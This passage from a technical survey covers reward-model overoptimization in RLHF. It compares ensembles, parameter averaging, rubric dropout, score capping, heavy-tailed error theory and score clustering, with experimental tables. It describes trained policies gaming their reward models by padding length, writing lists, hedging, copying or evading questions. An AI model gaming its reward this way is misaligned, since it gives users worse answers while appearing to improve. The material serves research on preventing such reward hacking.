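With a true variance of 1, a shared error of 0.25 and an individual error of 1, this gives:

| Models averaged | Gold gain per point of proxy gain | Gold gain from best-of-n, compared with perfect scores |
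| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 86% |
| No limit | 0.80 | 89% |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. It rises more slowly because averaging also narrows the spread of the proxy scores, so the highest of n scores is less extreme.

Errors of this kind only shrink the gains from optimization. Gold reward falls only when errors break the assumptions, such as when a few strange answers have huge errors.

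Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming normal distributions. They prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the optimal policy for the average reward model that the training procedure produces. Exploitation disappears in this limit if that average equals the gold reward, but if it is biased, the policy becomes optimal for the biased reward. The trained policy's gap from this limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but the worst-case constant grows exponentially as the KL penalty decreases. Strong optimization may therefore need far more models than weak optimization.

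### Mean, minimum and penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean score, the minimum and a version with a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ·variance

A made-up example with five reward models and λ = 0.5 shows how the rules differ:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5·variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
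| Good | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, exploits one model | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Bad, exploits all five | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Taking the mean lowers the score of the exploit that only one model overrates from 6 to 1.2, which is still higher than the good answer's score. The minimum and the penalty both rank that exploit last. But the exploit that all five models overrate ranks first under every rule.

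Taking the lowest of five scores reduces random error less than taking their mean. If the errors are independent and normal with variance 1, the minimum has a variance of 0.45 and the mean has a variance of 0.20. So the minimum should work better only when individual models occasionally overrate an answer badly.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be comparable, but the Bradley–Terry loss lets each model add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. These constants don't change the ranking by the mean, but they can decide which model supplies the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small multiple of the squared sum of each pair's two scores to the training loss, which keeps the scores centred near zero. The variance penalty is also sensitive to scale, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.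 Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtract the standard deviation, which doubles along with the mean.

### Ensembles against a gold model

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped a random 25% of the labels. The five proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the order of that data and the starting weights of the final scoring layer.

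In best-of-n with clean labels, none of the three rules overoptimized, even at n = 12,500, and they raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. With flipped labels, the improvement reached about 75%, and of the three rules, only the mean overoptimized.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and this penalty significantly lowered performance.

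Disagreement among the five models gives more direct evidence that the policy was exploiting errors specific to individual models. When PPO maximized the mean score, the variance between the models almost tripled during training. With flipped labels, the variance started much higher and still grew about 2.5 times. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. So a policy trained on the mean moves towards answers that some of the models score too highly.

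Most of the benefit came from the first four models, and adding a fifth model helped little. Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles helped at every proxy size and amount of data they tried, including with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy. An ensemble is usually a little more accurate than its members, so these results aren't evidence for preferring underfitting to accuracy.

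This setup suits ensembles rather well. The proxies trained for five passes over the data, and Zhu and colleagues expect this kind of training to produce accidental high scores. The gold model's scores also count as the truth, so there is no human bias for all five proxies to learn.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful answers. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, using different random seeds. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. On summaries, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

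A pretraining ensemble combines five reward models from separate pretraining runs, while a fine-tuning ensemble combines five that started from the same pretrained network. In a test on summaries, each method selected the best of 64 samples, and a larger T5 reward model compared the selected summary with one from the starting policy. The larger model scored the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model made the selection, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble, and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble.

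The difference was larger in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further. These are the larger model's average scores for policies trained to be helpful against the smallest reward models, with the ensembles combined by their mean:

| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
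| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretraining ensemble's score reached a higher peak under stronger optimization, but then also fell. With bigger reward models, the scores from pretraining ensembles did not fall at any penalty tested.

Those scores are probably too favorable, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it evaluated. PaLM 2, a Google model that was not trained on those comparisons, was also used to evaluate the policies. Its evaluations showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew.

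Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that pretraining ensembles failed to stop and found several:

| Task | What the policy learned to do | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful answers | Write lists | About 50% of answers, against 8% in the human data |
| Reddit summaries | Write longer summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copy from the post | Longest copied passage doubled |
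| Factual news summaries | Leave out numbers and shorten the text | Rapid fall in both |

Policies trained against single members of the ensemble mostly drifted the same way, partly because people preferred slightly longer summaries and the reward models extended that preference to lengths that rarely occurred in the data. The drift toward lists is harder to explain, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Only three of the five members led their policies to write about 50% of answers as lists, but the policy trained against the whole ensemble also reached about 50%, so averaging can preserve an error that a small majority of members make.

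A penalty for disagreement can't help when every model overrates the same answer. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work in which ensembles disagreed near the boundary between good and bad examples but were too confident far from the training data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point geometrically, arguing that disagreement reveals the part of the error specific to each judge but not the part they share. With human data, the rule for combining scores mattered little. The mean was usually best or close to it, and more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller models on summaries.

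*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit when training a policy on school mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check. Other language models judged the solutions, and using several judges instead of one made the reward smoother. But late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, which suggests that the policy had learned tricks that worked on all the judges.

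### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Running five reward models during policy training takes five times the memory and computation of running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the models' parameters instead of their scores, so only one network has to run. Averaging parameters would normally ruin a neural network, but it works for networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained one, apparently because their parameters stay close together. The fine-tuning runs differed in data order, learning rate and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

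Parameter averaging also seems to discard memorized labels better than score averaging does. Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels and combined two reward models using each method. The parameter average reproduced fewer of the flipped labels. It was only slightly more accurate on summaries from new policies, where all the accuracies were within about a percentage point of each other.

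Their explanation uses a simplified network. For a feature to affect the score, the network has to extract it from the text and the final layer has to give it weight. Suppose each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging scores over many runs makes the feature's effect proportional to p. Averaging parameters scales both the extraction and the final weight by p, so the effect is proportional to p². If one run in six has learned some quirk, score averaging leaves a sixth of its effect and parameter averaging leaves a thirty-sixth. The quirks that let a network memorize wrong labels tend to differ between runs, so parameter averaging removes most of their effect.

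A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full effect. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if all the reward models rely on length, their average will too. Under the formula, the length bias could even grow relative to features that fewer runs learn. If half the runs learn to check details and all of them learn to reward length, averaging scores halves the influence of details, while averaging parameters quarters it.

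In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with six averaged reward models beat one trained with the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. The AI labeler that supplied the training labels also judged the comparisons, so this test can't detect errors in the labels. When a separate control model with different pretraining measured gold reward, the reward collapsed later, and at higher KL divergences, as more models were averaged. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak reward.

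Ramé and colleagues had the resources to test score averaging with only two models, which limits their comparison. WARM also can't combine models from separate pretraining runs, although such models gave the most useful diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, give one network three separate scoring layers and use the lowest of the three scores. In their PPO experiments, gold reward was about as high as with the minimum of three complete reward models. The three scores come from the same internal features, so this result is surprising if diversity matters as much as the pretraining results suggest. The shared network trained for one epoch and the members of the full ensemble for three, so some of the benefit may have come from stopping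 earlier. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of sharing a network.

A Bayesian reward model expresses uncertainty within a single network. The version in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* describes each answer by a set of features that cannot be negative and are mostly near zero. It learns a probability distribution for each feature and for the weight that the feature gets in the score. These are accuracies in percent for reward models based on Gemma 2B, trained on 40,000 pairs:

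| Reward model | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Bayesian | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 |

The Bayesian model also relied less on length. On a test whose bad answers are deliberately long and well formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. A bias toward length is a typical shared error, so averaging reward models would keep it, but a different kind of reward model can apparently reduce it.

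Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unusual answers without relying on disagreement between reward models. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. Its predictions are accurate for similar answers and poor for unusual ones. Before choosing the best of n answers, they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each score. This can catch an exploit that every reward model would overrate, provided the exploit looks unusual.

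They tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard), training the small network only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
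| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty nearly eliminates the decline and also raises the peak, so this is a real gain in robustness. On the two unfamiliar tests, however, much of the improvement came from relying less on a poor reward model. The last row shows that selecting by the penalty alone, which means choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model's score, beat both other methods on those tests. Ordinary answers to mathematics problems are also often correct, so the method may do worse on tasks where the best answers are unusual. Early stopping has the same weakness.

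### Hiding some of the grading criteria

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt that a language model checks one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A policy can exploit this reward by learning a format that satisfies generic criteria, such as "well-organized", on every prompt.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, hide a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a gold judge on separate benchmarks. These are the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

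| Criteria hidden | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late average covers steps 400 to 600. Hiding criteria had little effect on the peaks but reduced the later decline. Training reward on the full rubric stayed about the same, so the policy wasn't simply learning more slowly. Each condition had only one run, but the advantage persisted when Yang, Guo and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full epochs.

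Rubric Dropout adds noise to the training signal rather than cancelling errors. GRPO trains on each answer's lead over the average score for the same prompt. Hiding a fraction f of the criteria multiplies that lead by 1 − f on average, but GRPO then rescales the leads, which removes the factor and leaves only the noise. The noise is largest for an answer whose lead rests on one heavily weighted criterion, and small for an answer that does slightly better on many. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of narrow exploits more than it slows general improvement, but they present this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

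Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method for the same reason that similar reward models weaken an ensemble. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a block raises that chance to 50%, and it improved gold scores further at every model size. Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most also did slightly worse, perhaps because the policy is exploiting those criteria.

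### How much of the error is random

Eisenstein and colleagues also report how much reward models agree about one another's choices. When one 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points (89% as large) when scored by models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and 1.68 points (76%) when scored by models from other pretraining runs. As a rough estimate, 24% of the gain appeared only in the scores of the model that made the choice. Across the three sizes and two tasks, this share ranges from 19% to 26% at the largest n tested.

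For the 3-billion-parameter models the share is almost the same at n = 2 as at n = 64, as the formula for normal errors implies. The formula also predicts how much an ensemble should help. If other models confirm a fraction c of the gain, averaging five of them should multiply the gold gain from best-of-n by

1/√(c + (1 − c)/5)

That is an improvement of 11% for a pretraining ensemble and 5% for a fine-tuning ensemble, a predicted ratio of 2.3. In the best-of-64 results, the pretraining ensemble improved the larger model's score by 0.25 and the fine-tuning ensemble by 0.11, a ratio of 2.2. For the two smaller sizes, the predicted ratios were 4.1 and 3.9, and the actual ratios were 4.8 and 4.3. At this level of optimization, a simple model of random plus shared error seems to fit the results well.

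The remaining three quarters of the gain is a mixture of real quality and shared error, and agreement between models can't separate the two.

Random error appears to play a larger part in the collapse under strong optimization. With the smallest reward models, moving from the best KL penalty to the lightest lowered the larger model's helpfulness score by 1.78 points with a single reward model, but by only 0.53 with a pretraining ensemble. On summaries, the score fell by 1.39 and 0.47 points, respectively. Averaging over pretraining runs removed about two thirds of the decline, and averaging over fine-tuning seeds removed 18% on helpfulness and 34% on summaries. These figures probably overstate the random share, because the evaluator had learned from the same comparisons. Rubric Dropout, which used an independent judge, reduced the fall from the peak on science questions by about a quarter,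 from 21.5 points to 16.4.

None of these estimates covers all the errors that underfitting is supposed to prevent. In the three-option example from Zhu and colleagues, a bad option wins its only comparison by luck. If five reward models are trained on that dataset and each fits the win fully, all five will rank the bad option first. Averaging their rewards will leave it first, while early stopping fixes the ranking. Comparing models trained on the same data would therefore classify this error as shared, even though it results from chance in the data.

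Measuring such accidents would require reward models trained on separate samples of comparisons. Coste and colleagues trained every model on all the data because models trained on less data perform worse. Their results with flipped labels suggest that using different seeds still captures some of the effect. All five models trained on the same wrong labels, yet they disagreed enough about new answers that taking the minimum of their scores prevented overoptimization in best-of-n.

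## Whether calibrating, capping or coarsening the scores helps

A developer can also change a trained reward model's scores before passing them to the policy, without changing the model itself. This takes little effort and works on any reward model, including one trained by someone else. The mildest change divides every score by a constant. Stronger ones flatten the highest scores, turn small differences into ties, or add random noise before an answer is picked.

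### Calibration by temperature

Temperature scaling divides every margin by a constant T, chosen to minimize the average of −log σ(margin/T) on held-out comparisons. Suppose the higher-scoring answer wins 88% of comparisons with a margin of 4, instead of the predicted 98%. An 88% win rate corresponds to a margin of 2, so if the other margins are too wide by the same factor, the best T is 2. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling often calibrates a model better than label smoothing does.

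Like any rescaling, this leaves accuracy and best-of-n unchanged, and under a KL penalty it only does what a larger β would do.

In GRPO it doesn't even do that, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers to the same prompt:

(score − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

T cancels from this fraction. *SetGRPO* (2026) uses this property as a sanity check. Shifting all the scores in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, should not change the training signal. The KL penalty is usually a separate term in GRPO's loss, so T doesn't increase the penalty's weight relative to the reward either.

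The same normalization magnifies trivial differences. Four answers that score 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 produce the same signal as four that score 0, 10, 20 and 30. If the first four are equally good, GRPO trains the policy at full strength on whatever quirk separates them. A transformation changes the signal only if it alters the relative sizes of the gaps within a group. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that non-linear transformations of continuous rewards do this. With only two reward values, there is just one gap, and the normalization undoes any change to its size.

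### Calibrated on the data, wrong on the policy's answers

Calibration is measured as an average over the test data, so a well-calibrated reward model can still be useless or favor exploits. A model that gives every answer the same score can't tell good answers from bad ones, but it predicts a 50% chance for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the winner is equally likely to come first or second. Now suppose a reward model scores an exploit 8 points above a good answer. Dividing the scores by T = 2 shrinks the lead to 4, which still gives the exploit a 98% chance of winning. Pairs like this are too rare in held-out data to affect T.

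The policy's answers also drift away from the ones the developer used to fit T, and Ackermann and colleagues show that this drift may keep standard training from finding the best policy, even with unlimited training data.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured how well calibration survives it. They turned a 27-billion-parameter language model into a judge that gives the probability p that a mathematics answer is correct. They averaged p over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied

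reward = σ(a·log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labeled answers from other models and kept them fixed while a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained for 100 steps. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the reward mattered.

On the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the judge's stated probabilities differed from the observed share of correct answers by 0.074 on average. For comparison, Agnihotri and Kapoor built a second judge from the same language model, taking the probability that an answer was correct from the model's next-word probabilities. They calibrated both judges by the same procedure on a fixed dataset, but the second judge's error on the policy's answers was 0.141.

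The policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% reached with rewards from the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of reward hacking, but the run was short, at a hundred steps. On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, when only 17% were. A policy trained on those problems alone improved less.

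### Capping the scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found a similar pattern with ordinary reward models. They compared the reward model's probability that the policy's answer would beat one from the starting policy with the win rate awarded by an AI judge. The two matched up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points in reward score. Beyond that, higher scores were much less informative about quality.

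Their remedy, Preference As Reward (PAR), flattens the scores in the unreliable region. It replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting policy to the same prompt. (By default they average over ten such answers, but one worked about as well.) The result is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the old one.

PAR follows the principles that the reward should have upper and lower limits, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts out level with the reference answers, where the sigmoid is steepest, so it learns quickly early on. By the time it scores 5 points above them, the slope has dropped from 0.25 to 0.007. But at a probability of 0.8, where the scores start to become unreliable, the slope is still 64% of its maximum.

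Fu and colleagues justify the limit mainly by its effect on PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward. Huge rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to overly large policy updates. They prove that the variance of the critic's target is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount factor. But they set γ to 0.999, which makes the bound a million, so the theorem doesn't explain much. There is a simpler argument for a much tighter bound of 0.25, because each answer gets its PAR reward once, at the end, and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 can't be higher than that.

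A cap also limits how much a policy can gain from a single extreme error. Take three policies and a reference answer that scores 0:

| Policy | Average raw score | Average PAR reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives a good answer that scores 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Gives an exploit that scores 30 one time in ten, otherwise answers that score 0 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Always gives the exploit | 30 | 1.00 |

On raw scores, an occasional exploit more than makes up for mediocre answers the rest of the time, but with PAR it doesn't. The sigmoid keeps the order of individual answers but can change the order of policies, because a policy is a mixture of answers.

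The policy that always exploits still scores highest, but its lead over the good policy has shrunk from 28 to 0.12, which a KL penalty can now exceed. If the starting policy produces the exploit once in a million samples, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of about 14 from the starting policy. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.14, which is larger than the new lead of 0.12 but far smaller than the original lead of 28.

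Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2B policies by PPO on UltraFeedback prompts, with a light KL penalty of 0.005. These are the results after one epoch. The win rate is against the starting policy, with a correction for length, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10:

| Scores used in training | Win rate (%) | Answer length | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 50.0 | 899 | 4.6 |
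| Raw | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.0 | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Five reward models with averaged parameters (WARM) | 60.7 | 1,073 | 4.7 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.1 |

In a separate run on other data, a policy trained on raw scores was asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with that of a trip to Las Vegas. It praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices. Clipping did not help in this run, probably because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores.

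The second-best method, rescaling by the minimum and maximum, is linear, so apart from the drift in those two numbers it only makes the scores smaller, which acts like a heavier KL penalty. It nearly matched PAR, which suggests that most of PAR's advantage over raw scores in this table comes from weaker optimization. Raising the KL penalty on raw scores from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. But PAR does seem to add something, because its win rate held steady in a second epoch of training, while those of WARM and linear rescaling fell.

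Fu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence, and they acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is keeping quality near the peak for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

A second set of experiments compared PAR with raw scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With Llama-3.1-8B and PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking and then collapse, while PAR kept the win rate above 60%. Gemma 9B showed the same contrast, and its win rate with raw scores fell to zero. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either kind of score.

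The effect was smaller under GRPO. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than PAR (84% against 81%). Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO having no critic to destabilize. GRPO's normalization may be another reason, since it undoes most of PAR's flattening of high scores and so pushes the policy almost as hard as raw scores would. For example, three answers that score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference get PAR rewards of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. After normalization these become −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the raw scores.

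### Heavy-tailed errors

A cap is better justified if a reward model's errors can be very large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as true quality V plus an error X and ask whether a KL penalty can limit the error. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Incomes and earthquake damage are common examples, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

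If the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, a policy can obtain an average score as high as one likes at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. It does this by moving a tiny share of its answers to extreme scores. To raise the average by at least 10 points, for example, it can give a share 10/t of its answers scores above t:

| Chance of a score above t | t | Share of answers moved | KL divergence |
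| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the more extreme an exploit is, the less the policy has to change to gain a given amount of proxy score from it. Nearly all of the policy's answers stay the same, so its true quality hardly changes while its proxy score rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

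They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. Something similar holds for selecting answers that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n. But if the error has a much heavier tail than quality, answers above a very high threshold are on average no better than answers picked at random. This is because when two heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary.

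Capping each answer's score removes the heavy tail, so the policy can no longer defeat the KL penalty this way. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing the policy's average reward instead makes the problem worse. The policy can then get nearly all of the available reward from a few extreme answers, and the KL penalty favors leaving the rest of its behavior unchanged.

The researchers tested whether scores from two real reward models have heavy tails, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, as were the smaller model's scores on random strings. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings were heavy-tailed. An automated search for strings that Starling would overrate found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text,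 but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that gave this string as 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13 from the Llama model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise had to create heavy tails artificially, partly by raising scores to a power, which keeps their order. The spacing of the scores can therefore determine whether the same ranking is safe or catastrophic under a KL penalty, but it makes no difference to best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes a large increase in the probability of a rare answer much more heavily. At order 2, the divergence would be 4.6 for both heavy-tailed rows in the table, so extreme exploits would no longer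 carry only a small penalty.

Heavy tails probably don't cause ordinary overoptimization. Gold reward collapses in many experiments even though real scores seem to have light tails, which suggests that the errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues also think that independence fails in practice. A cap is still an easy precaution in case a future reward has heavier tails, but it doesn't help if the reward model consistently ranks bad answers slightly above good ones.

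### Turning small differences into ties

Many questions have several equally good answers, but a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1, a public reward model, gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, gets −18.8.

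Accuracy benchmarks mostly test pairs in which one answer is better, so they miss the 18-point gap between the two correct answers. A policy trained on such scores learns whatever separates them. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two things, where u is true quality and ε is a tolerance below which a difference counts as a tie:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b))

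specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b))

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability, ranking every unequal pair of answers correctly, but poor specificity, failing to recognize ties. Suppose that true quality comes in whole steps, each worth one point of score, and that the reward model adds an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. If only identical scores count as ties, the model ranks every unequal pair correctly but never recognizes a tie. If scores within ε of each other count as ties, discriminative ability between neighboring steps is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is 2ε − ε². Their average peaks at 5/6, when ε is 2/3. If there are only two levels of quality, a threshold halfway between them raises both measures to 100%, because no error is large enough to move a score across it.

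In practice nobody knows where the thresholds are, so the method estimates them for each group of answers. It works as follows:

1. Score each answer four more times with dropout on a random 2% of the network, and take the standard deviation of the results as the uncertainty of the score.
2. Treat each score as a normal distribution and calculate, for every pair of answers, the probability that their true scores lie within a distance Δ of each other.
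3. Merge answers into clusters, as long as every pair within a cluster has a probability above a cutoff p.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the rank (a whole number) as the reward.

The settings for GRM, the regularized reward model from Yang and colleagues, were Δ = 5 and p = 0.6. If two answers score 2 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 2, the probability that their scores are within 5 points of each other is 76%, which is above p, so they can share a cluster. For scores of 2 and 9, the probability is 24%, so they can't. The ranks also act as a cap, because an exploit that scores 50 points above everything else ranks only one step above the next cluster.

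Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on the part of a benchmark that contains questions with several correct answers. They set the tolerance to 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. All figures are percentages:

| Reward model | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
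| Skywork V2 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| GRM | 41.4 | 78.5 | 97.0 | 82.6 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4 | 56.0 | 93.3 | 85.4 |

The gain in specificity is larger than the loss in every row, but GRM's loss is also large. By the benchmark's own standard, which requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one, GRM's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 35.3%. Much of that drop comes from correct and wrong answers landing in the same cluster.

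The benefit seems to come from the ties, and the dropout may not be essential. Averaging the dropout scores without clustering them did not improve any of the four reward models on the combined measure, and drawing more than four samples did not improve the clusters.

In the most relevant test for exploitation, the researchers planted a bias in the reward models' training data. Most of the data consisted of pairs in which one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20% of pairs, the answers were equally correct and the winner was the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions and then worse, especially with the 20% mixture. When asked to solve a riddle, it soon inserted "possibly" into nearly every phrase. A policy trained on clustered scores hedged a little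 more than before but kept its ability to follow instructions.

This bias toward hedging runs consistently through the training data, so the models in an ensemble would share it. Clustering the scores can suppress it by removing small differences between them, whatever their cause. This only works if the bias is smaller than the differences in real quality. If hedging raised the score as much as a correct answer does, hedged answers would get a cluster of their own.

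Viswanathan and colleagues also tried clipping the most extreme 20% of scores. This worked well when 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging but failed badly when 20% did. They suggest that when the spurious preference carries more weight, clipping undermines the real objective instead of limiting the exploit. A cap removes score differences at the extremes but leaves the small differences in the middle, and in this case the policy exploited those small differences.

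They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by GRPO with each of the four public reward models, at two KL penalties, and tested the policies on three benchmarks. This gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores, with three runs per condition. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and did not make it significantly worse in any. A gain of one standard deviation over three runs is weak evidence in a single comparison, but ten such gains with no significant losses are hard to explain by chance.

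These are the average scores on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where the untrained policy gets 47.2:

| Reward model | Penalty 0.01, raw | Penalty 0.01, clustered | Penalty 0.05, raw | Penalty 0.05, clustered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
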